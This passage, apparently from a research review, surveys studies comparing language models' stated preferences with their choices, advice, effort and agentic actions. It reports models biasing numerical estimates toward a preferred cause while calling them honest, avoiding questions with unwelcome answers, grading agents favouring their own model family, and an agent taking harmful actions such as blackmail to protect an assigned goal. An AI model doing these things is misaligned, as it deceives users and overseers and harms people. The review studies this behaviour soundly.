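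Their simplest measure of the gap is the difference between these two frequencies. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases and follows it in half of the cases, the difference is 0.4. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. A model can show a difference of this size without reversing its usual answer, for example if the frequency falls from 1.0 to 0.63.

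They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is how often the model endorses the principle and *q* is how often it follows it, then:

divergence = *q* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

This measure is larger when the model often does something that its stated answers made very unlikely. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 gives 0.51, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives 0.33, although both are falls of 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's underlying principles more deeply. But GPT would also score higher if it had given more one-sided answers to the general questions.

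In one item, GPT said that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a driverless car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. The researchers count the refusal to hit two people as a deviation. These answers don't seem contradictory, because accepting one death to prevent five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. Someone can also think a sacrifice is acceptable without choosing to make it.

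The pairs of cases that differ in a single detail are better evidence. GPT picked the more attractive woman when told that it was Peter, but picked the man who earned more when told that it was Kate, with the same looks and income. The chooser's sex changed the choice, yet when asked to explain, GPT talked about compatibility and didn't mention that Kate was a woman. But GPT may have been predicting what a typical man or woman would do, in which case the stereotype is in its beliefs about people.

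### Fifty-six values in twelve countries

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on a much larger scale. They asked about 56 values in each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion, for a total of 7,392 comparisons per model. In the first task, the model said how far it agreed with a value such as "Social Power". In the second, it picked one of two actions written by a language model, one meant to express the value and the other to reject it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task.

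The two answers disagreed in 14 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other models in between. The results look much worse on the study's main measure, the F1 score, which leaves out the cases where the model accepts a value both times:

F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + *M*)

Here *R* is the number of times the model rejects a value in both tasks, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a model accepts the value in both tasks 800 times, rejects it in both 100 times and gives mismatched answers 100 times. Its answers match 90 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is 200 / 300, or 0.67. The actual scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini. Because models accept most values, Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

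The direction of the mismatch differs between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then picked the action that expressed it 1,385 times, but accepted a value and then picked the action that went against it only 36 times. For Claude Sonnet 4, the counts were 203 and 903. A general tendency to claim respectable values and act on worse ones would not produce both patterns.

Some mismatches may come from the way the researchers linked actions to values. In an item about work in India, models rejected "Social Power" and then picked an action that began "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". This describes an ordinary manager, so picking it doesn't necessarily contradict rejecting "Social Power". The researchers asked people from the relevant cultures to check 90 of the actions and their explanations, and these reviewers judged 88 per cent of the actions correct. The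 12 per cent error rate is not much smaller than the gap the study reports.

People show a similar gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that express different values. They compared the values expressed in each respondent's choices with their answers to a standard questionnaire. Across ten broad values, the average correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people.

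The picks of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. The average person's picks also correlated with the average model's at 0.99, although individual people differed widely from one another. The picks may have agreed because the actions written for some values were better advice than the others. A respondent who always picked the best advice would appear to act on those values, regardless of its answers on the questionnaire.

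### What happens when models may answer "it depends"

A forced choice also hides whether a model has any preference. Gu and colleagues planned to compare a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of their general questions even though the prompts told it to choose. It did choose in the particular cases, but they left it out because they couldn't tell which principles it favoured.

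*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference neutral answers make. The researchers took 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and creativity, and 3,000 dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025). They found a model's stated ranking by asking it which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They found its ranking in the dilemmas by counting each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. For example, if a model chooses to report a lie that would have saved a life, truthfulness wins and protection and care lose.

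They ran three versions of the experiment on 24 models. When they allowed neutral answers, the model could also reply that the options were equal or that it depended. They left those replies out of the rankings. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
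|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much higher across models, at about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When a question forces a choice between privacy and truthfulness, a model with no settled view still has to name one, and its arbitrary answer counts as much as a firm one. Allowing neutral answers removes these cases, which explains the improvement in the middle row. With neutral answers allowed, generally more capable models also had closer agreement between their rankings (a rank correlation of 0.58 among 16 models), a relationship the forced questions had hidden.

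The improvement applies only to comparisons on which the model stated a preference, though. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48 per cent of the general questions, so the higher figure describes at most about half of the comparisons.

The last row doesn't show that models act against their values, because many of them gave neutral answers so often that the researchers had few choices from which to rank those values. If a model answers "it depends" to 98 per cent of the dilemmas, for example, only 60 are left for ranking 16 values. Some small Mistral models were neutral on nearly every dilemma.

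Forced answers can therefore create a gap between stated and revealed preferences by recording a preference where the model has none. They can also create agreement between the two, because a forced ranking puts the options in order even when the model has little preference among them. Researchers who report only forced answers can't tell how much of the gap or agreement they measure comes from forcing the model to choose.

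"It depends" is often also the correct answer. Davidson and Jeffrey dealt with preferences among sentences, or what sentences express, and "privacy" is not a sentence. Someone who says privacy matters more than truthfulness is generalising about many possible conflicts between the two. They may think privacy should take priority in most of them and truthfulness in rare emergencies. The dilemmas are mostly about emergencies, so the person's general answer and their choice in a dilemma could differ but come from the same preferences.

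Models can also favour different values when they answer in their own words. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues that Mahajan's team cite, tested models with both two-option choices and open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, models shifted from "protective" values, such as avoiding harm, to "personal" ones, such as respecting a user's autonomy. A ranking based on forced choices may therefore poorly predict what the same model writes to a user.

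Both teams also tried to close the gap by putting a ranking of values in the model's instructions. Liu's team improved agreement by about 23 per cent with a set of three values but only about 4 per cent with six. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of all 16 values, and agreement often fell, consistently so for the Claude models.

### The same situation, judged and acted on

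Having the model judge the same situation in which it acts removes the gap between a principle and a case. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 situations. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average waiting time in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but anything below 30 earns a bonus that would save three jobs, including hers. The model reads about Dana and says which option she should choose, then in a separate conversation reads that it is Dana and makes the choice itself.

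OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the situations that passed the study's checks, it took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in versions of those situations without the bonus or other pressure.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's choices also conflicted with its own judgments, but three other models showed no detectable gap between the two. One of the three, Tulu 3, starts from the same pretrained model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and differs only in its post-training, so post-training must affect whether the gap appears.

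The models could reason in writing before they judged, but had to act by giving a single letter. This difference also existed in the versions without pressure, so it can't explain why pressure widened the gap, though it may explain some of the gap itself. When Reblitz-Richardson had the two models with a gap reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments. A person might also give one answer on reflection and another in a hurry.

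### Choosing a task and then doing it

Dana and the hospital are made up, and a model can presumably detect this. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects on these grounds to calling such answers revealed preferences. When Gu's team told a model that it controlled a trolley or a car, the model faced no choice and had no good reason to think it did. Its answer might express a view about what one ought to do, or a guess about what a character would do.

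To address the objection, the study used enacted choices. Each of 20 models from ten providers received two tasks, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and immediately began the task it had picked.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Models usually favoured the short version more strongly when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative answers were equally long, which a dislike of long answers alone would not explain.

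This aversion to tedium increased with general ability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine that don't, but with so few models, that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 real questions from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. They created the leisure questions by letting models write essays on any topic they chose, then having a language model write a question that each essay could answer. For example, an essay on "The Intricate World of Mycology" led to a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

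Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The researchers scored the questions in *Elo points*, the system used to rate chess players. The best and worst categories were typically more than 600 points apart. A gap of 600 points means that a model would prefer the higher-rated category 97 per cent of the time.

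The name "leisure" implies more than this category shows. The essays show what a model tends to write when nobody gives it a subject, and the leisure questions invite similar writing, so the same writing habit could explain both without any wish for time off. What a model does with free time also depends on its tools. A language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and their most common subjects were memory and attention. But when given a computer terminal and the web, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

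Models also avoided questions when the asker was likely to find an honest answer unwelcome. They had rated a larger set of questions on 15 features, including this likelihood. A high rating on it lowered a question's score by 310 points when the other features stayed the same, so a model would pick that question over an otherwise equal one only about 14 per cent of the time.

*AI Revealed Preferences* calls this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids displeasing people by answering someone else's question. That may be right, but the models in the experiment couldn't stay silent or soften their answers. Their choices also don't show whether a model would answer honestly when a user asks it just one question, as is normal. The models might also avoid such questions because of some other feature that nobody labelled.

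The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations. Models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. Models agreed with each other less about work than about questions. The typical rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for question categories, 0.53 for work sectors and 0.46 for individual work tasks.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles on the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67), but the evidence from the work tasks is weaker. Several models chose between work tasks largely by position. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two otherwise equal tasks by 257 to 1. When the researchers left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation on work tasks was only −0.25, indistinguishable from zero. They reply that a model that chooses by position is incoherent anyway. This is a fair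 point about how reliably the model chooses, but it doesn't settle whether capable models have better-ordered desires.

### Task preferences and training

Anthropic, which develops Claude, measures its models' task preferences as part of its research on whether they have interests. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of results from the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the document that describes the model's testing), the company had models compare pairs from 3,600 invented tasks. In all the models tested, the strongest predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was the first model with a clear preference for tasks that called for "agency", meaning complex work with room to explore independently.

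We would expect post-training to produce the preferences for helpful and harmless tasks, since developers reward both. *AI Revealed Preferences* also found these preferences. Questions that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points, and those with a high risk of harm lost 120.

An aversion to tedium is harder to trace to a developer's aims, because many customers want a model for tedious work. The study calls such preferences "emergent", but it was done without access to the pretrained models from which these assistants were made. People often complain in writing about dull work, and a model could learn the aversion from that text before any developer rewards it for anything.

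### Whether doing the task gives the model a stake

Economists often pay participants in experiments according to their choices, so that misreporting a preference costs them money. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues that its design follows the same logic, with the task itself in place of the money. This logic holds only if the subject expects the consequence and cares about it.

The first condition plausibly holds here, because the model writes the letter and then does the task in the same reply. The researchers cut off the work tasks after about 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model had no information about the cutoff when it chose.

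The second is the point in question. Experimenters know before they start that people want money, but not that a model cares whether it sorts 20 words or 40. If it doesn't care, it loses nothing by either choice. It may then pick the shorter list because a bored person would, and having to do the sorting won't make it want the shorter list.

The design does achieve something more modest, which is to record choices that are part of the model's conduct, whatever their source. When a model picks the shorter list, someone gets a shorter list. A choice between two described trolley tracks, by contrast, may predict only other answers about trolleys.

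What a model chooses also depends on its beliefs, even when it has to carry out the choice. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI chatbots. In one set, most users wanted to exploit others. The researchers then had the models choose and do a task that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The preference for helping the user rather than a third party scored 1.57 in the original model and 0.15 in the copy trained on documents about exploitative users.

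The articles described what users are like but did not discuss whether to help them. An experimenter who saw only the choices might conclude that the trained model cared less about its users, when it may just have believed worse things about them. But the training changed more than beliefs about users, since it also raised the model's scores on a test of manipulative and callous traits. The pattern of task preferences was also less clear when the team repeated the experiment on another model.

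### Putting a price on a preference

Animals can't describe what they want, so researchers test whether a choice matters to an animal by making the preferred option harder to get and seeing whether the animal still takes it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted this method to several Claude models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*.

The researchers first asked each model what it would most like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. They then built a virtual house with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from imaginary users. One room's letters were about the model's favourite subjects, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and insulting criticism. The model toured all four rooms and then moved around as it liked, reading letters. In later sessions, the researchers added costs and rewards to the model's options.

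The models' stated interests correlated reliably with where they went and what they read, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. The models had stated these interests in separate conversations, so they couldn't have been copying their earlier statements. But as they explored, they had a record of their recent actions and their first impressions of each room, so a model could stay consistent within a session by continuing what it had already been doing.

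Attaching points to the rooms raises the same difficulty as the tasks. If a model gives up a favourite room to earn points, we learn how it trades off the room against points in a game, but not whether it cares about either. A consistent trade-off would at least make it unlikely that the model was wandering at random.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a wellbeing questionnaire, which covered topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Altering the prompt without changing its meaning generally led to different answers. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether either experiment measures a model's welfare.

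### Specific and general self-descriptions

Some gaps between words and conduct may arise because researchers ask about broad traits instead of specific intentions. With a standard personality test, they ask whether respondents see themselves as cautious, not whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in the game they are about to play. In people, broad traits seldom correlate with a particular behaviour at more than about 0.20, while correlations for specific intentions reach about 0.47.

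Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two kinds of question in 11 models. They measured behaviour with a card game that involves risk and with tests of sycophancy (whether the model goes along with others' opinions), honesty (whether its confidence is well judged) and bias in associating words with social groups. They ran each model many times with different settings and instructions, and checked whether runs with stronger self-reports also showed more of the behaviour.

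When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, specific self-reports on the first three tasks had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour. The best broad personality trait reached only 0.07. But the models' answers were still in the context when they acted, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the self-report and the behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
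|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the connection disappeared. The models' self-reports correlated fairly well across the two arrangements (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). So answering questions about going along with others had changed how the models then behaved, and their self-reports had not described a stable tendency.

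The more strongly a model's self-report expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more its associations followed stereotypes, and this held across conversations. A self-report can evidently predict behaviour well while being wrong about its direction.

Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive connection between specific self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues tried to restore it in the other nine models by giving each model a detailed character to play. Self-reports generally became more consistent across conversations, but none of the nine began to behave as it said it would.

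## Whether measured preferences affect advice, effort and agentic work

We learn what people care about from what they do as well as from what they tell us. Someone who prefers one charity to another will probably recommend it to a friend who wants advice, and may work a little harder at its fundraising sale. If a language model's preferences explain its actions, they should also affect what it does in conversations where nobody asks about them. Several teams have tested this by measuring a model's preferences in one set of conversations and looking for their effects in another.

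### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five unnamed models from two companies. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They chose 72 entities that a user might give money to, had each model compare every pair five times, and used the chess rating system to turn the answers into a ranking. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

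In new conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the first ranking, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.98.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the two questions are so similar. The researchers measured preference by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that believes one charity does more good than another has a reason to recommend it, whether or not it wants the charity to have the money, so consistent beliefs about charities would be enough to produce the correlations.

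In a later version of the study, Slama and colleagues gave the simulated users priorities that matched or conflicted with the model's preferences. They report that all five models still gave advice in line with their own preferences. When a model recommends the charities it prefers to a user with other priorities, it is doing more than repeating its answer to the preference question, though it may still be acting on a belief about which charity does more good.

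Models' opinions also affect their advice on questions with no factual answer. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) forces a model to take a side on such a question. In a new conversation, a user facing that decision says which way they lean and asks for advice. The study reports that models covertly steer their advice towards the side they took in the first conversation.

Refusals are harder to explain by beliefs about impact, because a model can always name the better of two poor charities. The models in the lottery experiment often declined to choose, so the researchers first supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. They then asked without those words, repeating each question up to 100 times and counting the attempts it took to get an answer. All five models took more attempts for entities they had ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

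Dislike of those entities would explain this, but so would controversy, since a model might rate a contested organisation as both less beneficial and riskier to recommend. The models' stated reasons fit the second explanation fairly well. When three of the models refused to choose among their highest-ranked entities, they nearly always said the decision was personal. They appealed to neutrality in 1 or 2 per cent of those refusals, compared with 27 to 30 per cent of refusals for their lowest-ranked entities.

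### Working for a cause

Slama and colleagues then looked for effects on the quality of a model's work. They used BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. A user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 in a competition, which the user would donate to one of the 72 entities.

Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they had ranked high, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

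That model also refused more often when a low-ranked entity would benefit, and in those cases it was more likely to object that helping would be cheating. The competition was the same whoever received the prize, so concern about cheating can't fully explain the difference.

The team found no effect on longer tasks in which the model worked as an agent with a web search tool and a computer. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require such tools, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But these tests used only each model's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities. On Cybench this gave 400 attempts for each group, so chance could produce a difference of several percentage points. When the team reanalysed the reading test with the same ten entities, one of the two positive effects disappeared. The agentic results are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they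 are weak evidence about an effect as small as those on the reading test.

### Promising an outcome in return for good work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used writing tasks because a model can do them better or worse by degrees, whereas a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for extra effort. The researchers first fitted utilities to seven models' forced choices about saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving animals, and adopting policies. Within each nationality, religion or species, utility rose consistently with the number saved, with an average correlation of 0.9998.

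They then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write the best essay, grant abstract, report on a technical failure, or translation from Chinese. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

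The researchers ran three other comparisons on the same tasks. In one, they added a plea for maximum effort. In another, they told the model it was "world-class" rather than "skilled". In the third, they compared a prompt whose sponsor would fund something harmful with a prompt that mentioned no sponsor.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
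| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The last three rows rule out several mundane explanations for the first. The models might always write as well as they can, or the judges might be unable to tell good work from slightly better work. The plea for effort rules out both, because it led to longer pieces with rarer words, and a separate model that scored features such as the depth of an essay's argument also found improvements. A third explanation is that models ignore what a prompt says about the sponsor, but they evidently took in that information, because their writing got worse for harmful causes.

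Both outcomes in a pair often involved saving lives, so the researchers also checked whether the low-utility outcomes were already good enough to bring out a model's best work. High-utility outcomes produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome, even when 1,000 lives were at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### What the null result leaves open

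Suppose a model does want the outcome and is deciding whether to try harder. The extra effort is worth *q* × *d* × *v*, where *q* is the model's degree of belief that the sponsor will really pay, *d* is how much the effort raises its chance of winning, and *v* is how much it values the outcome. The forced choices measure something like *v*. If the model thinks the competition is made up, *q* is close to zero, and even a very large *v* gives it almost no reason to write a better essay.

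The results for harmful causes only partly resolve this. The models' writing got worse when the same kind of promise involved a harmful cause, so something about the promise affected them. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm. Although the researchers had removed outright refusals, the mention of a harmful project could still have caused some reluctance in the remaining replies, even if the models didn't believe that any money would change hands.

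The plea for effort is also an instruction rather than an incentive, so a model that simply does what users ask would respond to it even if it didn't care who wins. The response to the plea shows that the models could have written better, but not that any outcome would motivate them to do so.

A model might also have a preference that doesn't affect its work. A conscientious translator takes as much care over a leaflet for a party she opposes as over one for the party she votes for, but that doesn't mean she has no political preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may similarly keep their preferences from affecting their work. This is plausible, since developers reward good work regardless of who benefits from it.

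The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The judges declared a tie on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, and the researchers left these out. At the top of the interval, the high-utility side would win 53.6 per cent of the remaining pairs, or about 51.7 per cent of all pairs if each tie counted as half a win. An effect of that size would hardly matter to a user. Finally, the researchers didn't test the most capable models available.

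Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats fitted utilities as a measure of what motivates a model. A dog show judge can rank forty dogs with perfect consistency and not want to take any of them home. Her ranking predicts what she will say about the dogs, including to a friend who asks which to buy, but not how far she would drive to get one. The models' rankings of outcomes in these experiments seem to work in much the same way.

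### Estimates that decide where money goes

Other experiments have found that outcomes can strongly influence a model's answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above 30 million, for example, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In other conversations, the researchers swapped the two causes.

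They set the threshold at the median of the estimates the model gave when nobody mentioned a bet. A model that ignored the bet should therefore send the money to the good cause half the time. A model's bias is 2 × (*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the share of its estimates that send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90 per cent of their estimates did so. GPT-5.6 had a bias of only 0.16.

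In one conversation, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimate as honest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't test whether preferences measured elsewhere predict behaviour, because Betley and colleagues infer the models' moral values partly from the biased estimates. The models may also have been trying to please the user, who presumably wants the money to go to a good cause. In another version, the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate landed on one side, and the bias was at or near its highest. When the estimate decided whether the user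 or the friend chose the charity, Claude models favoured the user.

The researchers used the same approach to study agents that grade written answers. One language model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them as coming from different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" than to those labelled "GPT-4o". OpenAI's agent Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. A shared belief about which of the two models is better can't explain both results. Adding an instruction to grade fairly eliminated the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

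### Random picks

In another experiment, the researchers did measure preferences separately, by asking models to rate 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, such as going to an observatory or skydiving. The models rated each activity by how much they would like the user to do it or would enjoy it themselves. In separate conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan asked the model to choose between two activities at random.

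Most models tended to pick the activities they had rated highly. A model might have done this for the friends' sake, so Betley and colleagues also had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user. With this second rating held constant, the correlation between a model's own preference and how often it picked an activity was 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation was only 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.8, whose picks followed its ratings of the user's welfare more closely.

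Giving the models a tool that flipped a coin removed these correlations. A clock removed them much less reliably, though a model could have made a fair choice by checking whether the number of seconds was odd or even. But the model still had to decide which activity "odd" stood for, and it could do this after seeing the time.

### Persistence

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked agents to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient. The tool for sending money always returned an error, so the researchers could count how many times an agent tried before giving up. They separately asked each model how much it would like each recipient to get a donation.

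Agents generally tried more often when they had said they liked the recipient. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients for each model, the last two could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

Here the preference and the behaviour are much less alike than in the lottery experiment, so a connection between them is more interesting. But giving up early needn't show a lack of desire. In one attempt to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after three errors, reported that no money had left the wallet, and asked the user whether to continue. A cautious agent might check with the user sooner when the recipient is controversial, even if it wanted the payment to go through just as much. The researchers left out refusals, but this kind of caution could still affect the remaining attempts.

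Having a choice also seemed to affect persistence. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro persisted longest when the user let them pick the recipient, even though the recipients they picked were also on the researchers' list. Gemini was still trying in 68 per cent of these runs when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth out of 15.

### Reported motivation

The experiments so far vary who benefits from a model's work, but Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) varied the work itself in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it. Each model was more likely to choose the task it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice,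 it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average.

The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* also had to do the tasks they chose, but Nahum and colleagues stopped each reply just before the work began. Nahum and colleagues measured performance in other sessions, where another language model judged the results. Models tended to do better on tasks they had reported more motivation to do, with an average correlation of 0.33.

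A desire to do the task is only one possible explanation for the correlation between motivation ratings and performance. The tasks included counting to a billion, which no model can finish in a reply, and some that a model might refuse as illegal. When the researchers asked about the sources of motivation, the answers fell into two groups, one about interest, challenge and value, and the other about mastery and fear. Both groups correlated strongly with overall motivation. A low rating may therefore reflect a model's prediction that the task will go badly, and a correct prediction would produce the same correlation.

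The ratings also reflect what people say about tasks. They correlated at 0.47 with human participants' estimates of how motivated a typical person would be. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do.

The researchers kept the task the same and added an encouraging or discouraging sentence before it. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but encouragement like this had mixed effects on how well they did it. Discouragement reliably reduced effort and performance. These results resemble those of the writing competition, where harmful causes lowered quality but desirable outcomes did not raise it. However, one of the discouraging sentences included the words "no point in trying hard", which a model could have taken as permission to do less.

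### Protecting an assigned goal

A model can also act on a goal that someone else gives it. In some safety tests, an agent learns that it will fail at its assigned goal unless it does something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied how one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, resolves such conflicts.

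They first had the model judge which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They fitted one scale to the answers about goals and another to the answers about harms. They then paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, and had the model answer with a single letter whether it would cause the harm or give up the goal. The two scales explained 56 per cent of the variation in answers to conflicts left out of the fit. The model's separate judgments about goals and harms therefore predict how it trades them off, at least when it answers both kinds of question in the same short format.

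The researchers next had the model act on its answer by calling one of two tools. They inserted the answer letter themselves to see what the model would do after each one. It took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after the letter for the harmful option, and about 3 per cent of the time after the other letter.

Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that in this setting a preference expressed as a single-letter answer carries over to action. But the model acted on the letter inserted into the conversation even when it would have chosen a different one, and how strongly it leaned towards the inserted answer hardly mattered. This is good evidence that a model acts consistently with what it appears to have said. The evidence for an underlying preference would be stronger if the choice and the action had taken place in separate conversations.

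The researchers wrote fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts and varied how they presented them to the model. In the last three versions, the model worked through a simulated mailbox over several steps.

| What the model had to do | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Call a tool | 73.8% |
| Act in the mailbox, with the conflict spelled out | 45.3% |
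| Also work out which action would save the goal | 25.4% |
| Also find the relevant messages | 2.8% |

In the bottom row, 84 per cent of runs ended without the model either doing the harm or declining to do it, so the row does not show that the model nearly always refused. Among the runs that did reach a decision, roughly one in six was harmful.

The table also shows how much a preference can seem to change when only the form of the answer changes. On the same conflicts, the model was about twice as likely to choose harm when it answered by using a tool as when it answered with a single letter. The single-letter answers were more useful for ranking the conflicts by risk. Adding the fictional scenarios made these answers much less harmful overall, but the ranking stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

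### Where a preference has room to act

Across these studies, preferences most clearly affect advice, whether a model refuses, and answers that directly decide who benefits. Some evidence suggests that they also affect persistence. They have little or no effect on the quality of work, except when the work serves a harmful cause.

This pattern may depend on how directly a model can bring about the outcome. In the giraffe experiment, the number a model chooses determines which cause gets the money. In the essay competition, a model has to write better than unknown rivals, and the judges have to notice. A weak preference might shift a rough estimate but not improve a whole essay. The sending tool falls in between, because trying again is easy but doesn't guarantee success.

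The studies also differ in the outcomes they compare. The giraffe bet usually sets a good cause against a bad one, while the essay competition often compares saving many lives with saving one. The lower quality of writing for harmful causes suggests that avoiding bad outcomes might account for much of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because the bias in the giraffe estimates persisted when the only possible donation was to a good cause.

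Differences between models could also explain the results. The strongest effects on estimates came from some Claude and Gemini models, and the essay competition included neither family. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same models both tasks with the same outcomes. If a model shifted its giraffe estimate to save the people it ranked highest but wrote no better an essay for them, the difference between the tasks would probably be the reason. If it did neither, its ranking would probably have little influence on what it does beyond answering questions about its preferences.

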